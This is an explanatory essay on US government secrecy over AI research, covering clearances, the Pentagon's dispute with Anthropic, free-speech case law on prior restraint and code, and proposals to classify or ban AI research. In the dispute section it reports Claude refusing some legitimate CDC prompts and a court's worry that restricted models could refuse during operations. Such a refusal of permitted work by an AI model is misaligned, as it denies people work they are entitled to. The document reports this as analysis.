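Someone asked to hold back a result can ask what authority is behind the request, what it covers, when it ends, who will know about it, and what others will fix in the meantime.

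Even if the company intends to agree, an official should state in writing whether the request is voluntary and name any law that would apply if the company refused. Otherwise, the company's lawyers cannot tell whether the company is required to comply.

The scope of a request should match the danger. Asking researchers to withhold the details of an attack is a much smaller request than asking them to stop using models to study ciphers. The 1981 scheme applied to manuscripts, so a researcher could keep working while the NSA read one. An arrangement for one field can also spread to others. Inman soon suggested similar arrangements for other subjects, including computer hardware and crop projections.

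An agreement to withhold a result should end on a set date or when the necessary repairs are finished, whichever comes first. For example, a company might agree in December 2026 to withhold an attack until June 30, 2027, or until the affected browsers and servers had switched, if that happened sooner. The agreement should also end early if someone else publishes the attack. An official who wants an extension should have to show which repairs are late and why.

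The people who need to know include the maintainers of the affected software, friendly governments, and the congressional committees that oversee the NSA. The company should also have a right to tell an independent expert, who could check the attack and the official's claim about the harm. If nobody outside the agency and the company knows about the request, nobody can notice when its purpose changes from fixing the flaw to exploiting it.

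The last question is the most useful, because an official who can answer it well can usually answer the others well too. If nobody is fixing anything, delay only postpones the harm. IBM's long silence did little harm to DES users because the design already included the fix, but it left FEAL's designers to repeat a mistake that IBM knew how to avoid.

| Question | Review scheme of 1981 | AI cryptography in 2026, as of December 8 |
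|---|---|---|
| What authority supports the request? | None; authors took part voluntarily | Nobody has publicly named any |
| What does it cover? | Manuscripts on cryptography before publication | Reportedly all AI-powered cryptography research at three companies, perhaps with an exception for small teams working with the NSA |
| When does it end? | After a prompt review, and the author could publish anyway | No end date reported |
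| Who knows? | The author, the NSA and, in a dispute, an advisory committee | The companies, US officials and Britain's cyber agency know at least part of the findings; the public knows only that weaknesses exist |
| What do others repair meanwhile? | The scheme included no repairs | Federal agencies are upgrading under the June order; Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027; others are moving at their own pace |

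## Running an AI company under secrecy rules

US officials had arms manufacturers in mind when they wrote the rules for classified contracts. Those companies can give a secret aircraft project its own building and staff. This separation is harder for an AI company because most of its researchers contribute to the same few models.

### Getting a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance by itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs classified information for specific work. The company then signs a security agreement with the government and appoints officials to run its security and watch for insider threats. Those officials and the chief executive need personal clearances at the same level as the facility clearance, so they must be US citizens.

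The Pentagon's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Personal Top Secret clearances took around eight months on average in early 2025, according to official figures. Investigators search an applicant's criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The government pays for these investigations, but the company pays for secure premises, security staff and the salaries of employees waiting to start the work they were hired for.

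A frontier company may release several models in 18 months, so it may prefer to work through a partner that already has approval. Anthropic's models reached classified systems through Palantir, a data analytics company, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. In early March 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, but the military was not yet using their models on classified systems.

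### Foreign owners

The company must also tell the government about foreign ownership, control or influence, including foreign stakes of 5% or more, foreign directors, and large debts to foreigners or large revenue from them. The usual remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A minority stake without a right to a board seat | Board resolution | The company formally denies the investor access to classified information |
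| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | Cleared American directors oversee the classified work |
| Control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board, but the company needs extra approval for Top Secret and some other information |
| Control, with stricter separation | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans exercise the owner's votes |

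Frontier AI companies raise so much money that some of it comes from abroad. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. Foreign investment does not automatically prevent a company from getting a security clearance, but a cleared company has to report significant changes in its foreign investment, so a large funding round can lead to a new review of its clearance.

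### Secure rooms and separate networks

People who handle the most sensitive intelligence do so in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. They leave their phones and fitness trackers outside, and their computers have no connection to outside networks. An engineer there cannot look up a paper online, and can use an AI coding assistant only if someone has installed it on the secure network.

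Even less restricted government systems can be slow to work on. One unnamed US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The comparison was with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the surrounding software matters as much as the model.

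Experts disagree about how much of an AI company would need such protection. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, proposes that every researcher have a clearance and work in a SCIF. It argues that companies should accept a 10% slowdown, because progress at 90% speed is better than losing the whole lead to theft. The 10% figure is an assumption, and the comparison also assumes that rivals would otherwise steal everything and that the new security would stop them.

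Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights. Only small groups would need the strictest isolation. This argument is convincing for weights but less so for algorithmic secrets, since researchers can't improve a method without knowing it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, which weakens the case for putting everyone in a SCIF.

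Classified work also limits what staff can publish. A contractor needs the agency's approval before releasing even unclassified information about a classified contract. Employees with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for review, even after they leave the company.

### Dividing a research team

Nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo that AI Frontiers cites. Among those working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had Chinese undergraduate degrees and 37% had American ones. These figures do not show how many people at a frontier company would be ineligible for a clearance, because some graduates of Chinese universities are now US citizens and some graduates of American universities are foreign nationals.

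Permanent residents cannot get a security clearance, even though the export rules treat them like citizens. When the government needs a rare skill, it can grant a foreign citizen limited access to classified information below Top Secret. Naturalised citizens are eligible for a clearance, although relatives abroad may slow the investigation.

Suppose eight researchers on a team of 20 cannot get clearances. Before the work was classified, any two of the 20 could discuss it, which made 190 possible pairs. Afterwards only the 12 cleared researchers can, which leaves 66 pairs, about a third. The other eight may spend weeks on a problem that their colleagues have already solved but are not allowed to discuss with them.

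The loss would be smaller than this estimate if most pairs rarely talked, and larger if one of the eight invented the method. Giving the classified project to a separate team from the start would reduce the harm, but the project would lose the help of some of the company's best researchers.

Some staff would also leave. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. That is an extreme case, and a secure office floor in San Francisco would probably drive fewer people away.

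### Cloud computing, customers and investors

A company can offer a classified version of its model only to cleared users on approved networks. US agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had an acute shortage of advanced chips and had not set aside enough money for facilities to house them. A company with a clearance and a willing customer may therefore still have to wait for somewhere to run its newest model.

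The company also learns little from how the government uses its model. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, gives users' prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model after delivery, so to improve one it has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon then test. With its commercial models, by contrast, Anthropic can detect some misuse as it happens and sometimes intervene.

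Federal securities rules keep classified information out of public filings, but a company must still report its overall results. In July 2025, for example, Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics programme without describing what it was building. An AI company could similarly disclose the cost of a secret project without revealing its purpose.

An informal request for secrecy is more awkward for the company, because the exemption covers only information that officials have classified. If an agency asks a listed company to delay an important product, the company's lawyers may conclude that it has to tell shareholders about the delay. They would then have good reason to ask for a formal order.

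### Training a model on classified data

Companies' models could previously read classified documents but not be trained on them, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon planned to have companies train separate military versions on classified data, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which cites an MIT Technology Review report. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Officials planned to test the training on unclassified data first.

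The company would copy its commercial model into the secure data centre and train the copy there, so only the copy would become classified. The company could bring in later commercial models but could not take the trained copy out. Each new model would therefore need its own classified training, or the military version would fall behind.

Some lessons could return to the commercial side, depending on what they reveal.

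| Lesson from the classified project | Could the company use it commercially? |
|---|---|
| The trained weights, or answers from the classified model | No, unless officials review and release them |
| Which intelligence tasks the model did badly | Probably not, because this could reveal what agencies do and where they are weak |
| A general training technique that works equally well on public data | Perhaps, if the contract's security guidance treats it as unclassified |
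| A bug in the company's ordinary training software | Usually, if the company can describe it without mentioning the classified work |

Most of the arguments would be about the third row. An engineer who learns in a secure room that a certain mix of data works well cannot forget it when designing the next commercial model. The company should ask officials to settle in writing, before training begins, which kinds of technical findings are unclassified. It could also repeat the experiment on public data, though a cleared engineer who suggested it because of a classified result might already have revealed something.

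The Intercept (2026) obtained Pentagon agreements with four AI companies and found that all of them already provide for an exchange of data and expertise. Google, for instance, agreed to help inform the department's AI strategy. Through these exchanges, companies learn what the military wants, which may be worth more to them than any single training technique.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

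In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

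Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The contract gave the Pentagon fairly little leverage, since it was worth at most $200 million over two years. The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though it made this estimate in a lawsuit in which it had reason to stress the harm. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

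Anthropic had some leverage too, because it was the only company whose models the Pentagon was using on classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called relying on a single model a mistake. Vincent reported that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September 10, more than six months after the ban. Michael said that some users preferred the replacements. A supplier in Anthropic's position can therefore be slow and inconvenient to replace, but it loses leverage as competitors catch up.

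Secrecy also made Anthropic's terms hard to enforce. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow its restrictions. When an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. OpenAI reached its own deal hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, and three days later it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Metz that if the government broke the clause, OpenAI could cancel the service and sue for damages but could not force the government to comply.

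The courts have reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, because overly restricted models might stop working during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

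This argument is stronger for refusals trained into a model than for remote interference. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had delivered, but a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by testing a model for refusals before using it.

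On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. The prediction was based on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

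For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to other agencies. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described much the same division in May, when both cases were still undecided. Other officials have been more willing to accept limits than the Pentagon was. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that month on a new AI contract that omitted the "any lawful use" wording and would bar using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

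The dispute was about how the government could use a model, but the same pressure could support an informal request for secrecy.

### Who gains

Anthropic's American competitors have benefited most clearly so far. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified AI work with eight companies, none of them Anthropic. The dispute explains Anthropic's exclusion, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy rules in general, because Anthropic already had a clearance.

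| Possible winner | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies that already have clearances | The Pentagon moved classified work to Anthropic's competitors | Slow vetting could protect them from newer companies |
| Defence contractors and cloud providers | Anthropic reached classified systems through Palantir, and agencies rely mainly on Amazon's cloud | New AI companies may have to share revenue with them |
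| Foreign companies | None of the business Anthropic is known to have lost went to one | They could recruit researchers who cannot get American clearances, and sell to customers who fear sudden restrictions |
| Developers of open-weight models | No clear gain yet | Customers can keep running a model they have downloaded, even if its developer later falls out with the government |

Established contractors do not always gain. Several trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to rework products that included Claude without clear guidance on what the ban covered. A contractor that sells access to another company's model can lose its product because of a dispute it has no part in, so it has good reason to support more than one model.

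## Challenging secrecy in court, and writing a law that would survive

A company challenging a secrecy order in an American court can argue that no law allowed the official to issue it, or that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The free-speech argument is strongest against a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, because courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. They are more willing to allow punishment after the speech, when a jury can judge its effects.

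### When a court will stop publication

In 1971 The New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop the Times and The Washington Post, but the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Stewart's opinion, which Justice White joined. They would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The newspapers would have lost without their two votes, so this test has more influence than most separate opinions. Justice Brennan would have required harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, which is a stricter test.

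The history was already classified, but as Mark and Scher point out in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the government still had to ask a court to stop its publication. An agency that marked an AI company's paper "Secret" would have to do the same. Its case would be much easier if the company had promised to keep the information confidential. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had broken his promise to submit the manuscript for review.

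### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the managing editor of The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The magazine maintained that the author, freelance writer Howard Morland, had used only information any diligent person could find. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned to ask the magazine not to publish. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued on March 8, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication a day later.

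The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, which is secret no matter who produces it. Some of the facts were public, but the government said Morland had combined them with others into something new. Warren agreed and extended the ban on March 26. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), he conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and get the bomb sooner.

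Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited their publication. He also reasoned that a court could later correct a wrongful ban on an article, while a nuclear war would be irreversible. This reasoning is hard to limit, because a judge who imagines a large enough catastrophe could use it to justify banning almost anything.

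Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. An official trying to restrain AI research, which no comparable statute covers, would cite that remark. But it is weak authority, since it comes from one trial judge at an early stage of a case that no higher court decided. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, ending a ban that had lasted about six months.

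### Encryption code as speech

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for his academic paper, his source code and even his instructions in English. It conceded that the paper needed no licence, but only after Bernstein sued in 1995.

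Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into object code that computers can run but people can't easily read. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They rejected the government's argument that code loses its protection as speech because it can control a computer.

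The judges then found that the export rules gave officials too much power over publication. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and the rules set no more specific criteria. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing, had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger, so the judges did not need to apply the Pentagon Papers test.

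The judges in this case expressly gave no opinion on whether object code is protected, because Snuffle involved none and neither side had offered evidence about how people used such code. Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the judges denied it protection.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000, according to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016). Mark and Scher also write, mistakenly, that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

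Bernstein then challenged the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer assured the trial judge that officials did not want researchers emailing them "every time they change something in an algorithm". *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that the judge relied on such promises to end the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Brausch says that Bernstein lacked standing, the right to bring the case, while Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, says that the dispute was not ripe for decision. Either way, the 1999 opinion no longer binds any court, even in California, though a company can still quote its reasoning.

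The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but said an electronic version might need a licence. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code. They added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government must show real harms rather than conjecture. Because the export rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether national security justified the rules.

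### Papers, code, weights and access

These cases give different degrees of protection to the things an AI company might want to release.

| What the government restrains | Likely protection | Main difficulty for the government | Main difficulty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research paper | Strong | It must prove direct and immediate harm | A practical attack on a system in use might meet that test |
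| Source code | Fairly strong | Programmers use code to explain ideas | Courts also consider what the code does |
| Model weights | Uncertain | Researchers study and share published weights | Nobody can read weights as they read text |
| Access to a running model | Uncertain | Users receive information in the answers | A court may see a service rather than speech |

A ban on a paper about cheaper training would probably fail because any harm would be far from immediate. It would depend on who read the paper, what they built and how they used it. Mark and Scher suggest that research done in a commercial setting might get less protection than academic work. That seems doubtful for a scientific paper, since a paper is not an advertisement and the newspapers that printed the Pentagon Papers were businesses too.

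Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable programming languages and discuss them with one another. Weights are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code. The comparison is reasonable, but *Bernstein* does not support their conclusion about weights, because the judges left open whether the First Amendment protects object code.

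The best reply to the objection that people cannot read model weights is that the judges in *Bernstein* looked at how specialists used source code, not at whether an ordinary person could read it. A developer that publishes weights could offer similar evidence, because researchers download them to study how a model works, check its maker's claims and share modified versions. The First Amendment also protects a song stored as a digital file, even though nobody reads the numbers in the file.

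This reply is persuasive for published weights but not for weights that a company keeps private, because the company is not using those to communicate with anyone. Mark and Scher are therefore probably right about most frontier models. Courts might still uphold some restrictions on published weights. They have upheld restrictions on code for copying DVDs and making untraceable guns, mostly because of what the code could do. A court could similarly uphold a narrow restriction on a model that reliably helped people make biological weapons.

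Restricting access to a running model affects its users as well as the company, and Mark and Scher think a model's output is probably protected as the speech of the person using it. If officials restrict a model because of what people might learn from it about pathogens, they are regulating content, so they would normally need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher find support for such a rule in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban legal training for designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But the Court distinguished this direct help to the groups from independent advocacy, so the case is a weaker precedent for withholding a model from the general public.

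Calling a restriction an export control would not necessarily avoid these problems. The judges in *Bernstein* reasoned that export rules burdened the plaintiff's own right to speak, regardless of what rights foreign readers had.

### A company's challenge, step by step

Suppose that an agency orders a company not to publish a training method, and cites classified evidence that a foreign military would use it.

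The company must first establish standing by showing that the order harms it, which is easy if it has a paper ready to publish. The company can sue without applying for a publishing licence if officials have unlimited discretion over granting one. Keeping the case going until a court rules is harder. The government ended Bernstein's case by relaxing some rules and promising not to enforce others, and Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit once Anthropic restored access to Fable. An agency that expects to lose can withdraw its order and still claim the power to issue another.

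The company would then ask which statute authorised the order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now set up a general system for classifying AI research, and they are probably right. But an order to one company is less obviously a major question, and judges disagree about how far the doctrine reaches into national security. The statutory argument is still a good one to put first, because judges usually prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case without them.

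Administrative law would ordinarily require the agency to give reasons supported by evidence, and to invite public comments before issuing a general rule. But an agency can skip the comments if the rule concerns military or foreign affairs, or if it has good cause to act quickly. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a claim of good cause for a rule on revoking the licences of pilots whom officials considered security risks, though the government had issued the rule more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Most export control decisions are exempt from the requirements to give reasons and invite comments.

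The Constitution's guarantee of due process still applies. Before the government takes away liberty or property, it must usually give notice and a fair hearing, although it can act first in an emergency, for example to seize spoiled food. To decide what procedure is required, courts weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fuller procedure.

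Classified evidence makes a fair hearing difficult. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a US naval site. It won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), appeal judges in California held that the Treasury should have given an Islamic charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a clearance see the evidence, if it could do so safely. But they found the error harmless because they thought the result would have been the same. An AI company should ask at the start for an unclassified summary, access for a cleared lawyer, and access for a cleared technical expert, because a lawyer alone may not be able to tell whether the agency has misunderstood the company's method.

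If the company wins, the court will probably cancel the order or make the agency reconsider it. Compensation is a separate and harder claim. What happens before the final ruling may matter more than the remedy. Bernstein won an injunction in 1997, but it had no effect while the government appealed. Judges are reluctant to allow publication during a case because nobody can make a published method secret again, so the company could lose its lead before it wins.

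### Why a request is harder to challenge

If the government only requests secrecy, a court has no order to cancel, and a company that agrees to the request will have trouble claiming that the government forced it to.

Courts treat some informal pressure as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats to suppress speech. An AI company could cite Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal" for dealing with companies that ignored the voluntary testing scheme, but it would still need to connect that general warning to the request it was challenging.

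Outsiders have an even harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued over federal officials' pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected their suit because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A university cryptographer who loses access to a model after a private request from the NSA would face the same problem, since the company could say it had simply changed its terms of use.

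The Progressive avoided this difficulty by refusing. Within a day of its lawyer's reply, the government had to go to court and start producing evidence. A frontier company could also refuse, but it has more to lose than a small magazine did.

### Proposals to restrict AI research

Some writers want the government to have much broader powers over AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposes securing the leading laboratories against foreign spies. Mark and Scher examine a law for classifying AI research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop some research altogether.

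| Proposal | Mechanism | Scope | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Government help in locking down private laboratories | Weights and algorithmic secrets | Vetting, isolated data centres, regular attack tests by the NSA or a similar agency, and prison for leaks |
| Mark and Scher | A statute letting an agency classify AI research | Sensitive research, including private and university work | Criminal penalties, and court orders against publication |
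| Scher and colleagues | A treaty led by the United States and China | Large training runs, and research that advances superintelligence or undermines monitoring | Inspections, tracking of AI chips, national bans and sanctions |

The case for locking down AI laboratories depends on how much a stolen idea could be worth. Situational Awareness estimates that algorithmic secrets could give American companies an advantage equal to 10 to 100 times more computing power. Its main historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard, another physicist, urged him to keep the result secret, and he reluctantly agreed. German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and had no published measurement to correct them. Historians disagree about how much this mistake delayed the German programme. No law required Fermi to keep quiet, so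 the example is better evidence for voluntary restraint than for government control.

This proposal has a legal advantage because companies and employees can agree to most of it by contract. The main objection is to the purpose of the secrecy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) accept that a US national project would make it harder for criminals and terrorists to get dangerous AI, but they think racing to dominate the technology would create high risks of war, authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI.

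Mark and Scher's proposed statute would fill the gap in authority, but it has a constitutional problem. They advise Congress to avoid blanket bans and target research that threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes information secret before any official has examined it. An AI law that did the same would ban much harmless work, and a court would probably strike it down.

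They also want Congress to exempt the scheme from the usual rulemaking procedures. Two White House reviews can take up to 90 days each, and public comments take another 30 to 60 days, so a rule could be out of date before it took effect. The need for speed is a good reason to shorten these steps, but outside researchers would use the comment period to tell the agency if it had misunderstood their field.

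Secrecy is also harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear technology. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard even after the basic physics is public. AI research needs much less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip. A better training method can also improve a medical model as easily as a dangerous one, whereas a hydrogen bomb design has few peaceful uses. Warren already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while a judge asked to ban an AI paper might have only forecasts of what it could lead to.

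The draft treaty tries to address physical control by monitoring chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with roughly four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Since about half of the innovations Scher mentions needed fewer than eight H100s, much of the banned research could continue below that threshold.

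Scher therefore looks for ways to monitor the researchers themselves. His 28 options include inspectors based inside companies, rewards for whistleblowers, and review of some papers before publication. He says penalties could include prison. He speculatively estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. This assumes that governments would enforce the ban, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

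A treaty would not remove the First Amendment problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution forbids. Limits on training would be easier to defend than limits on research, because running thousands of chips is conduct that officials can measure, while a ban on publishing or discussing an algorithm would restrict speech directly.

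Aaron Scher helped write the legal analysis, the treaty and the paper on verification. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The agreement among the three documents is therefore not independent support for their arguments, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

### A statute with a better chance

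A secrecy law would be more likely to survive if it covered only a few specific dangers, such as a practical attack on a cipher in use or a working design for a biological weapon. It would also need a fair procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court within a short time limit and prove the case for a ban, and required the court to decide promptly. The judges in *Bernstein* measured the export rules against these requirements.

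For example, Congress could let an agency stop publication of such an attack for 14 days. The order would then lapse unless the agency had sued. A judge would see the classified evidence, hear from a cleared lawyer and expert for the company, and rule within another 30 days. Any ban would end after six months unless the agency proved that people still needed time to replace the cipher. A patent secrecy order has none of these protections.

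Under this law, officials could not suppress a cheaper training method just because China might use it, since the harm would be too indirect. To protect that kind of advantage, the government would have to rely mainly on the company's security, on contracts and on whatever export controls the courts would uphold.

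## Keeping research publishable

Most researchers who want to publish never need a court's protection, because a presidential directive and the export rules already leave most open research unrestricted, provided the researchers have not agreed to limits on it.

### The 1985 directive

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study had found in 1982 that universities and open publication accounted for little of the technology lost. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), therefore makes it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding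 agency must classify the work. The agency should decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and review the grant periodically.

The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not protect a training method that OpenAI developed with its own money. It also lets statutes impose other restrictions, such as export controls and patent secrecy orders. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon warned of a loophole.

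No president is known to have revoked NSDD-189, although one could do so without asking Congress. In 2010 the Defense Department told its staff that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the National Academies have found that a newer category, controlled unclassified information, has made the boundary between open and restricted research less clear. Agencies use it for information that is not classified but must still be protected, so researchers can face restrictions even when their work is unclassified.

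### What the export rules exclude

Two exclusions from export rules matter for AI research, and both apply to companies as well as universities. The first, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. It also covers manuscripts intended for publication, so an author can send a draft to a foreign co-author or journal editor. This text was in force in August 2026.

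The second covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presents *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* as the current rule, and the section was in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* in August 2026. Researchers lose this protection if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that restricting team membership by citizenship has the same effect.

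| Term in a research agreement | Does the exclusion still apply? |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights | Yes |
| The sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal confidential information it supplied | Yes |
| The sponsor must approve publication of the results | No, until the restriction ends |
| Only US citizens may join the team | No, until the restriction ends |
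| The authors voluntarily show a paper to the government | Yes, if they follow the outcome of the review |
| A general reminder that the government may classify the work | Yes |

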